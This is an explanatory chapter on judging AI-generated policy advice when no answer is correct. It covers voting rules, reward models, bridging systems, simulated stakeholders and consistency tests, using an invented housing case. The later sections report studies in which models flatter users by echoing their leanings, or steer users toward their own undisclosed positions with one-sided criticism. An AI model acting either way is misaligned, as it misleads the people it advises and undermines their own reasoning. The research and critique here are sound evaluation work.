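Accurate forecasts cannot settle which goal the invented city should pursue, so the evaluator might ask stakeholders to judge the advice, then combine their rankings or ratings into one collective result. This is called preference aggregation, and the rule used to combine the judgments can determine which advice scores highest.

Suppose three AI systems each write a memo. Memo A argues for allocating places by vulnerability, memo B by expected benefit and memo C by waiting time. Applicants, housing providers and taxpayers rate every memo out of 10. For simplicity, everyone within a group gives the same ratings.

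| Group | Share of voters | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40% | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Providers | 35% | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Taxpayers | 25% | 5 | 3 | 8 |

### One set of ratings, three winners

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so memo A wins with 40%. Memo A also has the highest weighted mean rating, at 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.95. The Borda count gives a memo two points for each voter who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. Memo B wins this count because three-quarters of voters rank it first or second. An evaluator who wants to avoid advice that any group finds terrible might compare the memos' lowest ratings, in which case memo C wins.

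| Rule | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40% | 35% | 25% | A |
| Weighted mean | 5.95 | 5.2 | 5.7 | A |
| Borda points per 100 voters | 105 | 110 | 85 | B |
| Lowest rating from any group | 2 | 3 | 4 | C |
| Pairwise majorities | Beats B, 65 to 35 | Beats C, 75 to 25 | Beats A, 60 to 40 | None |

The last row is a cycle, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever memo the evaluator declares the winner, at least 60% of voters prefer one of the others.

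All five calculations are correct, but they give weight to different things. Plurality doesn't account for how much the providers dislike memo A. The mean does, but in it that dislike is outweighed by the applicants' enthusiasm. A council that reads only "memo A came first, with 5.95" can't know that two other defensible rules would have ranked another memo first.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining two or more voters' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all five of the conditions he set.

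| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for any rankings the voters may submit |
| Collective ordering | The result is a complete ranking without cycles |
| Unanimity | If every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B |
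| No dictator | No voter's preferences prevail whatever the others want |

No rule can meet all five conditions, though each looks modest. Pairwise majority voting breaks the second, as the cycle shows. The Borda count breaks independence. Memo B wins when memo C is on the ballot, but if the evaluator withdraws memo C, memo A beats memo B by 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. In the same way, adding a third AI system to a test can reverse the order of the first two.

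Giving up the first condition is sometimes reasonable. If the options lie along one line, such as from low to high spending, and every voter prefers options closer to their own favourite, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The three housing rules do not lie along such a line.

Using ratings also avoids the problem, because Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. The mean rating always produces an ordering, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the order of A and B depends only on the ratings of A and B. But the evaluator must assume that one point means the same to everyone. Suppose the applicants never give a 10 and rate memo A at 7 instead, though they like it just as much. Memo A's mean falls to 4.75, and memo C wins. The rule that compares lowest ratings also depends on this assumption, since it treats an applicant's 4 as better than a taxpayer's 3.

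The evaluator could try to put everyone on the same scale by stretching each group's ratings so that its favourite memo gets 10 and its least favourite gets 0. The means become 5.0 for A, 4.2 for B and 5.3 for C, which changes the winner again. Stretching also makes the order of two memos depend once more on which other memos are included. If memo A is removed and the ratings are stretched again, B leads C by 7.5 to 2.5, although C was ahead before.

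### Scores from pairwise votes

Many collections of opinions about AI answers contain neither ratings nor full rankings. People see two answers and pick one. To turn millions of such choices into a leaderboard of chatbots, evaluators commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer or system a score u and assumes that

probability that a beats b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

In the Bradley-Terry model, two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an option that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred to the other. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Developers also use the model to build reward models, which predict which answer people would prefer and which developers then use to train chatbots.

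For the three memos, with every pair compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. These scores imply that A should beat B 48% of the time, but it actually wins 65% of the time. No set of scores could fit these votes well, because scores put the memos in a single order, while majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A leaderboard that published only the scores would hide this cycle.

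The scores put the memos in the same order as the Borda count, and a mathematical result explains why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines data that leave out something that influences people's choices, such as who they are. It proves that with unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry method ranks options by how often each one beats the others on average, which is a form of Borda count. A developer who pools votes from different groups this way is therefore using a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it.

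Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and gives the other 20% a benefit worth ten points. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but the chatbot learns to leave the grants out because four in five users prefer answers without them. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from pairwise choices alone, since these choices don't show how much each person has at stake. Pairwise choices do rank the options by average benefit in some cases, for instance when people's hidden differences act like the same random noise on every option.

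Borda's rule can also pass over a majority's first choice. If 60 of 100 voters rank the memos A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A, memo B beats memo A by 140 points to 120. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) applies conditions for voting rules to reward models, including the requirement that a majority's first choice should come first. It notes that a reward calculated as a weighted sum of an answer's features may not satisfy these conditions, and looks for the smallest adjustments that would make it do so.

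Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the housing case, the taxpayers like memo B least, but it wins the Borda count. If they falsely rank memo A first and C second, A wins with 130 points to B's 110, an outcome they prefer.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores. They used a dataset in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in scores with the helpfulness judgments alone and 77% with the harmlessness judgments alone, but only 53% with both combined. An evaluator can take a drop like this as a warning that people judged by different standards, but cannot tell from it who disagrees or why.

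### Reporting by group and choosing a jury

As with a divided expert panel, the evaluator can avoid much of this by publishing each group's ratings without a total. Separate results also protect minorities when the evaluator checks a model grader against people. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, simulated pools of ten annotators split into two groups with different standards. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, even when it was somewhat less consistent than the humans. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even when it was more consistent than the humans.

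Sometimes a system has to give a single answer even though people disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that operators should state openly whose judgement their system follows. Its method trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The operator then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men with certain backgrounds. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the result.

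When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times the share in a large existing dataset. The method's predictions of individual jurors' toxicity ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. Predicting someone's view of an insult is probably easier than predicting their view of a ten-page memo, so the city would need to test the method on its own material.

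Whoever allocates the seats can still decide the verdict, just as whoever picks an expert panel can. The software can show the council how much the verdict depends on the allocation, but not how many seats the applicants should have.

### Rewarding support across opposed groups

Bridging methods favor statements supported by people who usually disagree. Polis, an online consultation tool that Taiwan's government made famous, shows participants short statements one at a time. Participants can agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that every group supports. One of its measures, group-informed consensus, multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in another scores 0.18, while one with 60% in both scores 0.36.

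The groups that Polis reports depend on decisions by the software's developers and by the organisers. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with about 6.9 million votes in total. The software can report only two to five groups, and it reuses part of the previous calculation each time it updates them. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations that allowed a comparison. Journalists and officials often treat this number as a finding about the public.

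Polis's software also influences what participants see. When it picks the next statement to show, it is designed to give 121 times as much weight to a statement that ten out of ten voters agreed with as to an equally divisive one that all ten rejected. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. Organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and about half of organisers had to approve each new statement before anyone could vote on it.

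Community Notes, a system on the social network X, uses bridging to decide which corrections appear under misleading posts. Users write notes and rate one another's notes from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The system then fits this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = overall level + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

X's Community Notes system infers each rater's position on a single line from who agrees with whom. A note's helpfulness score is what remains after the model accounts for people's tendency to like notes from their own side. X publishes notes that score about 0.40 or higher, subject to further checks.

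The city could score memos the same way. Suppose 90% of raters are on one side and give the first memo 0.9, while the other 10% give it 0.1. Everyone gives the second memo 0.7. The plain averages are 0.82 and 0.70, so the first memo ranks higher. If the two sides are at +1 and −1, the overall level is 0.3 and raters don't differ in generosity, the first memo has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a position of 0.4, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. The second has a helpfulness of 0.4 and a position of 0, so only the second reaches the threshold.

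X replaced simple majority voting with this method on 28 February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared the months before and after the change in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, though they also rated one another more negatively. The new method gave a verdict on fewer notes. Ten outside evaluators scored 80 notes from each period and gave the later notes a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155). Other things on the platform changed over the same months, so the study cannot show that the new method caused these differences.

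A single line may be too simple for the disagreements it represents. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, they found that X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division over institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse. Still, residents of the invented city may disagree about taxes and also about whether to trust the housing department. A method with one line could miss a memo that wins over people on both sides of the second dispute.

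Bridging also needs many ratings. In *Needs More Ratings* (2026), 33.7% of the 529,847 notes plotted had enough support relative to opposition but too few ratings to be published. A city with three memos and a few hundred raters would have trouble estimating anyone's position. A memo can also please both sides by being vague, as a consensus statement can.

### Generative social choice

An evaluator can produce a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion instead of looking for one winner. The list is useful for checking whether a memo has left out a major view. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) describes a method that treats every possible statement as a candidate in an election and uses a language model to search among them.

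The model predicts how much a given person would like a statement, and it writes statements that many people in a given set should like. Each person controls an equal share of the list's total length. The algorithm begins by looking for statements that people would like very much. When a statement's supporters together control enough words to cover its length, the algorithm adds it to the list and removes the people it represents from consideration. It lowers the required level of approval step by step until the words run out. In a 100-word summary of opinion on the housing rules, the applicants would get about 40 words, the providers 35 and the taxpayers 25. If the model made no errors, no group with enough words for a statement that all its members liked would end up with only statements that they all liked less.

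Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had a higher average score than four simpler methods on every dataset, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant. For Bowling Green it averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the next best method averaged 3.06. However, GPT-4o gave the scores, because the researchers could not ask the original writers. The scoring used a different procedure from the one inside the system, which makes it less circular, but the two procedures' predictions correlated only weakly, so at least one of them often mispredicted what people would like. Hundreds of Americans took part in a pilot of an earlier version of the method, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

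*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) returns to the search for a single statement, but gives minorities a limited veto. Roughly, a group with 40% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it. In tests, two voting rules, plurality and the Schulze method, sometimes picked statements that fell far short of this standard. Statements written by language models came close to meeting it, but did much worse when the model was poorly tuned to the population. ChatGPT generated both the statements and the voters' preferences, so the tests compare the rules but do not measure whether real people would accept the results.

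### Combining expert and public views

A city may want to count expert opinion as well as public opinion. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, built a method for this and tried it on policies against three harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had proposed the measures and rated them. The researchers, whose fields include law and journalism, acted as the experts and estimated costs. A language model rewrote stories about each harm as if a set of measures were in force, and another rated how bad the harm still seemed. The score for a set of measures was

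score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public rating

For political manipulation alone, there were 31 measures, which make about two billion possible sets. A search algorithm looked for high-scoring sets under different weights.

| Weights | Measures in the chosen set, on average |
|---|---|
| All three equal | 1 |
| Harm reduction only | 11 |
| Half harm reduction, half cost | 3 |
| Half harm reduction, half public rating | 7 |

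Leaving out cost also let in measures that the experts considered illegal or technically impossible, in two-thirds of the runs where this could happen. Barnett and colleagues conclude that policymakers should see how the weights change the outcome, and they recommend excluding impossible measures from the start.

Even with equal weights, the formula favours very short lists because it adds up the costs of all the measures but averages their public ratings. Adding a popular measure always raises the cost and may not raise the public rating at all. This helps explain why the equal weighting usually chose a single measure. An evaluator who combined expert and public ratings of the housing memos would make similar choices about what to add and what to average before anyone set a weight.

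### What simulated stakeholders can show

Barnett and colleagues used a language model in place of human raters because people could not have read stories for so many combinations. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) simulated the stakeholders themselves in *Conditional Endorsement*. They created 3,200 imaginary Canadians from the records of a national survey of adult skills, then had GPT-5-mini play each one and rate 20 policies from Canada's AI strategy. The researchers say the answers are not estimates of public opinion.

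That caution is justified. The descriptions given to the model included how much each person used digital technology, so differences between frequent and infrequent users may reflect the model's assumptions about those groups. When Das and colleagues paired simulated people with opposing ratings for a discussion, the second speaker began by explicitly agreeing in 91.6% of cases, which real opponents rarely do. Wali and Tayyab compared simulated citizens with participants in a real deliberative poll and found that the simulated citizens changed their opinions in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

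Simulations can do better with richer information. Das and colleagues cite a study in which simulations built from interviews with 1,052 people predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the city would have to interview real applicants to build such simulations, and it could ask them about the memos in those interviews.

Some researchers want chatbots to consult simulated people whenever a user asks a contested question. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose a few simulations from a large pool, for example 10 from 1,000, so that their answers represent the pool proportionally. A group that makes up 40% of the pool has a claim to four of the ten answers, and the strength of that claim depends on how much its members agree. The method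 represented the pool better than random selection did on political questions and personal advice. The experiments did not measure how closely each simulation resembles the person it stands for, so they do not show whether the method represents the public.

Who is in the pool also matters. According to a blog post on simulated committees from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, certain injustices may never come up if, for example, nobody includes an advocate for indigenous health.

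For the housing memo, simulated stakeholders are most useful for finding questions. A simulated applicant without a phone might object to the department's plan to offer places by text message, and a caseworker could quickly check whether that is a real problem. The evaluator can also use simulated votes to test the counting software before the real ones arrive. If 70% of simulated applicants support memo A, the evaluator should not report that 70% of applicants do. Even a perfect prediction would not give applicants the chance a vote does to take part, bargain or refuse.

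### Liking advice and being well served by it

Real votes on advice are limited too, since people can like advice that does them little good. Kumar and colleagues' raters, for example, put different advice first when asked which was best overall than when asked which would do the most good over the following months. People also usually rate advice before anyone has seen its effects. Suppose the applicants gave memo A a 10 because it forecast that nearly every tenant would keep their home, but would have given it a 6 had they known that a third would lose theirs. The lower rating would reduce the memo's mean from 5.95 to 4.35 and move it from first place to last.

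Das and colleagues asked separately about support, effectiveness and personal benefit. In their simulation, 99.5% of support ratings were in the upper half of the scale, compared with 56.4% of personal benefit ratings and 35.9% of effectiveness ratings. Among simulated adults who had never used a digital device, the figures were 90.4% for support and 12.3% for personal benefit. These results illustrate how a single approval score could hide a belief that a policy will not help, though they do not show that real Canadians would answer this way.

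The questions need careful wording. "Effectiveness" in this study meant improving adults' understanding of AI, so a privacy law could get a low score even if it protected privacy well. Low personal benefit is not always a flaw in a policy either. Nearly all the simulated people supported a policy on Indigenous leadership in AI but expected to gain nothing from it, since most were not Indigenous. A taxpayer who will never need supportive housing may have equally good reasons to support memo A.

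*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, the proposal for consulting simulated people, argues that when a question has no correct answer, the main danger is that a model steers users to a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. Users who have been steered may still be satisfied, so popular advice can also serve people badly in this way. The evaluator could check for steering by asking readers of memo A to state the best argument for memo C.

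### Who chooses the rule?

If the counting rule can decide the winner, people can dispute the choice of rule as well. Suppose the city puts that choice to a vote. Applicants will favour plurality because it picks memo A, providers will favour the Borda count because it picks B, and taxpayers will favour comparing the lowest ratings because it picks C. If each group likes a rule exactly as much as the memo it picks, whichever rule is used to count this vote will win it. Plurality wins with 40% under plurality voting, the Borda count wins with 110 points under the Borda count, and comparing the lowest ratings also wins under its own method. A further vote on how to count this one would have the same problem, as would every vote after that.

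The list of voters raises the same difficulty. The 400 applicants are 0.2% of the city's 200,000 residents, so someone must have decided to give them 40% of the vote. If every resident had one vote and nearly all of them thought like the taxpayers, memo C would win under every rule in the table. Using technical tools does not avoid such decisions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that bridging and the other explicit aggregation methods each enforce a particular view of representation.

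One reply is that people can agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this argument about constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Someone who expects to be in the majority on some questions and the minority on others has reason to want a rule that is fair to both. The argument is stronger for a rule that will cover many evaluations than for a single vote on housing, where the applicants already know what they want.

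Another reply is that the regress stops in practice because the council has the authority to choose the rule, and residents can vote the council out. That makes the choice legitimate, but it could still be wrong, as with the council's vote on housing.

The evaluator can also narrow the dispute. If a fourth memo gets 3 from applicants, 1 from providers and 2 from taxpayers, all three groups rate it below memo B, and any rule that respects unanimity will rank it lower. The city can discard it without settling the rest of the dispute. For the remaining memos, the evaluator can publish the results under several rules and several sets of voters. Publishing the ratings by group as well would let anyone who suspects bias in the choice of rules apply another rule and tell the council what it changes.

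## Tests that need no correct answer

When the city judges advice against an expert panel, a deliberative poll or a vote, it uses a standard from outside the AI system and has to defend its choice of standard. For some purposes it can avoid that choice by comparing the system's answers with one another. Suppose that on Monday the system recommends Q for the last place, and on Tuesday it receives the same files in a different order and recommends P. The city can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing who should get the place.

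### Why two answers can be incompatible

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that testers often lack an "oracle", a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. They check relations between several outputs instead. For example, replacing a word in a review with a synonym should not change whether a program classes the review as positive.

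Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI systems whose decisions people cannot easily check. Their tests have the form

if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(y₁, y₂, …)

where the x's are inputs and the y's are the correct answers, which nobody knows. If the inputs are related in way P, the correct answers must be related in way Q. When a system's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the test cannot show which. Someone who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Similarly, the chance that at least 80 of the 100 tenants keep their homes can't be lower than the chance that at least 85 do.

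Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists. The housing question has no answer that all the stakeholders accept, but the argument still works if the relation holds under every rule the stakeholders defend. Rules A, B and C all ignore the order of the files. If a system picks Q for one order and P for another, it has made one mistake by rule A, which picks P both times, one by rule B, which picks Q both times, and two by rule C, which picks R both times. The nurse and the budget officer can both object to the system without agreeing on who should get the place.

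### Five changes to a housing question

A consistency test checks that advice stays the same when only irrelevant details change, and changes when relevant ones do.

| What the evaluator changes | Housing example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Who should get the last place?" becomes "Which applicant should the city house?" | Pick the same applicant |
| Order of options | The files arrive as R, Q, P instead of P, Q, R | Pick the same applicant |
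| Nothing | The evaluator repeats the question in a new conversation | Pick the same applicant |
| Identity | P and Q exchange names, but the rest of each file stays the same | Pick the same file, whatever name is on it |
| Relevant context | A note adds that Q has just moved into a permanent home elsewhere | Stop recommending Q |

The evaluator has to decide which details are irrelevant, and stakeholders may disagree. An extra year on the waiting list matters under rule C but not under A or B, so a test that required advice to ignore waiting time would penalise advice that follows C.

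Some tests are valid under all three rules even though they involve disputed details. Suppose Q's chance of having a home if Q gets no place falls from 30% to 20%, and nothing else changes. Rules A and B now give Q a stronger claim, and rule C leaves it unchanged, so a system that moves Q down the list fails under all three rules.

When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make bail decisions, adding crimes to a suspect's record sometimes made the model more likely to grant bail. That model is very old, but highly skilled systems can be inconsistent too. The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess better than any human, on 200,000 positions whose rotated or mirrored versions are equivalent. Rotating or mirroring the board changed its evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

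### Nuclear crises, asked five times

Foreign policy has some of the most detailed tests, because experts there often disagree about the right course. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios and varied the countries in them to make 66,473 questions. Of the seven models they tested, all from 2024, some recommended escalation significantly more often than others, but differences on intervention, cooperation and alliances were not statistically significant. Three models recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option scenarios. None did so for China, India or Russia.

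An overlapping team then tested how stable such answers are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight newer models. The team varied the country and added sentences to the text to produce 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times per model, for about 380,000 responses. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

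Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Agreement was higher on arms control, at 65%. It reached 99% on whether a country should build nuclear weapons, because the models almost always advised against it.

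A model that chose the same option 85% of the time on every prompt would give five identical answers to about 44% of prompts (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), close to the observed 43%. It would also give at least four identical answers to about 84% of prompts. The actual figure was 67%, so on some prompts the models' choices must have been much closer to random. The researchers also shuffled the options before every run, so the disagreement combines random variation with any effect of order. Order seems to have mattered little in the escalation scenarios, but Llama 4 Maverick chose the second of the two arms-control options 65% of the time.

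The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In the 2025 benchmark, the United States was among the countries that models most often advised to use force. The models and questions differed, so the results do not contradict each other, but a bias that appears in one task may be absent or reversed in another.

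Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, because some may be appropriate. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. An applicant's neighbourhood, like a country's name, can imply relevant facts. If the evaluator moves Q's last address across the city, the system may infer something about rents or family nearby. Stating those facts in both versions of the file makes such inferences less likely to affect the result.

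Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points and those of GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 by about 4 points. The other five models showed no significant change. The increases are not clearly mistakes, because a threat to a country's survival is arguably relevant to the decision.

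Fixed options can also make answers inconsistent. When the researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 40 of 136 responses. In arms control, all 14 responses that chose it proposed cooperating on conditions. A housing system that would recommend giving 70 places by rule A and 30 by rule C might alternate between A and C if the test offers only those two. The evaluator should let the system answer freely at least once before counting how often it switches.

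### The same fashionable advice for every company

A system can also fail by giving the same answer when the facts call for a different one. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between opposed business strategies. One choice was between long-term and short-term growth, and another was between using technology to help workers and using it to automate their jobs. The researchers expected the choices to vary if the models were responding to each company's situation.

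*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the models usually clustered around the same options across 15,000 simulations. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often left the preference in place. *AI Strategy Consulting* (University of Duisburg-Essen) reports that detailed descriptions of the company reduced the preference only modestly. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina) calls this "trendslop", meaning advice that follows management fashion instead of the logic of the case.

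A company that tested these models only by rewording its question would often have found the advice stable. It would have missed that the advice also stays the same when the question describes a different company.

The researchers suggest that models learn the connotations of words from their training data, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. This is plausible, but the models' choices alone do not establish it. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies instead of choosing one. The University of Duisburg-Essen advises executives to treat these mixed recommendations as a warning sign, but a mixture may be the best option for a wicked problem.

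### Could uniform advice be correct?

An adviser can give nearly everyone the same recommendation without ignoring their circumstances, as a doctor does when telling every smoker to stop smoking. Most companies may do better by planning for the long term, and if so, a good adviser would recommend it nearly every time. Expecting good advice to vary assumes that companies need different advice, and counting identical recommendations cannot test that assumption.

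To tell sound advice from habit, the evaluator needs cases in which even supporters of the usual recommendation would abandon it. Suppose a system recommends rule A to all 20 invented cities. The evaluator writes a second version of each case, adding that an audit found the vulnerability scores no better than random numbers and that the city cannot replace them this year. Before the test, the nurse, who normally favours A, confirms that using those scores would make no sense.

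| | Recommends A, original cases | Recommends A, scores are random |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Second system | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The first system's unanimous answers on the original cases may have been justified, because it stops recommending rule A when the reason for the rule disappears. The second system recommends A almost regardless of the facts, and the original cases alone could not have shown this difference.

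A second design tests whether the recommendation depends on a rule's content or on how the rule is described. In half the prompts, the evaluator describes rule A as "a modern, person-centred pathway" and rule C as "the old list". In the other half, C gets the flattering description and A is "the old scoring form". If the recommendation follows the flattering description, the wording explains the advice better than the merits of either rule. If the system recommends A under both descriptions, the evaluator has ruled out one bad reason for choosing it, but whether A is the right rule for an ordinary city is still in dispute.

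### Whose view does the advice follow?

An evaluator can also vary who is asking. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and the authority of AI. The researchers first made each model choose between two opposing answers, six times per question. They call the answer it favoured the model's own position, though this describes only how the model behaves when it has to choose, not a belief.

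In fresh conversations, a user then mentioned leaning towards one answer and asked for help thinking the question through. Two language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score means that the reply supports the tested model's own position. If s₁ is the score when the user leans towards that position and s₂ the score when the user leans against it,

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

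ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Suppose the housing system picks rule A when it has to choose. Its reply to the nurse, who leans towards A, scores +3, and its reply to the budget officer, who leans towards B, scores −1, which is mild support for B. Own influence is 1 and ask influence is 2. Both users would get +4 at one extreme, which the researchers call conviction. At the other, compliance, the nurse would get +4 and the budget officer −4. A system that never takes a side scores zero on both own influence and ask influence.

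The next table gives the results for 50 public policy questions that users said they had been asked. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the first two by addition and subtraction.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Average score, user agrees with model | Average score, user disagrees | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 | 3% |
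| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whichever side the user already favoured. Claude and Muse usually reached no verdict. When the researchers made them choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude on 4%.

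On average, Grok strongly supported users who agreed with its position and gave close to neutral replies to users who disagreed. This is weaker than overriding the user, which is how Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok's behavior. Some individual replies did override the user. On cancelling student debt, for example, Grok's replies all began with "No", whichever way the user leaned.

These differences do not come from a lack of ability, because all six models argued either side at nearly full strength when the researchers asked for the best argument for it. The models also pushed their own positions hardest on moral questions and least on public policy, so a test on policy alone would underestimate the effect.

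The models criticised the user's view one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own position and in 16% when it matched. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not mention having a view. Claude was the exception, disclosing a view in 42% of its critical replies.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of the three models whose weights are public. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, on that activity. The probe identified Ministral's own side on policy questions with 88% accuracy, against 53% for the baseline, even though Ministral's advice mostly followed the user. Altering the activity reversed the advice of two of the three models. The position therefore doesn't seem to result only from the forced choice, although the probe may partly detect something broader.

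The scores have weaknesses. The two judges were closely related to the tested GPT and Claude models, and nobody has checked their scores against human ratings. Each type of request used only one English template, so different wording might change the results.

Pradhan and colleagues do not say which behaviour is best, and it probably depends on the purpose. If the nurse and the budget officer both consult a compliant system before the council meets, each will arrive with better arguments for the view they already held. If the system is high in conviction, both may arrive leaning towards rule A without knowing that it influenced them in the same direction. The city can find out which kind of system it has by asking each question twice, once from each side's point of view.

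### What changes when the city changes vendor

The choice of product matters even when staff use it only to read documents. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models the same rubric for scoring AI policies on five subjects, such as national security and civil rights. The models usually agreed on a policy's main subject but differed on the others. For the AI provisions of an American defence law, GPT-5.2 gave safety a score of 46 out of 100, while DeepSeek gave national security 38.75 and two of the other subjects zero.

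The same team describes the consequences for government buyers in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). One example is a since-revoked American rule on which countries could access the most powerful AI systems. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all identified it as a national security policy. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also found its cybersecurity, compliance and audit provisions, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. An official who relied on Grok's summary could have missed the audit provisions.

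A reading that finds more subjects is not necessarily better. The researchers compared the commercial models with their own scoring program, which measures how close a text is in meaning to each rubric item. The program's scores are widely spread, but it cannot distinguish provisions that promote something from those that restrict it, and the researchers do not claim that it is superior. The commercial models also received at most 35,000 characters of each text, so their input may have left out the later parts of long laws.

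Carvão and colleagues argue that the pattern is systematic because it held across 91 policies and another 883 documents. Random variation is unlikely to explain a pattern across so many documents. But the models all received the same prompt, and a different one might have changed the pattern. The researchers leave testing other prompts to future work.

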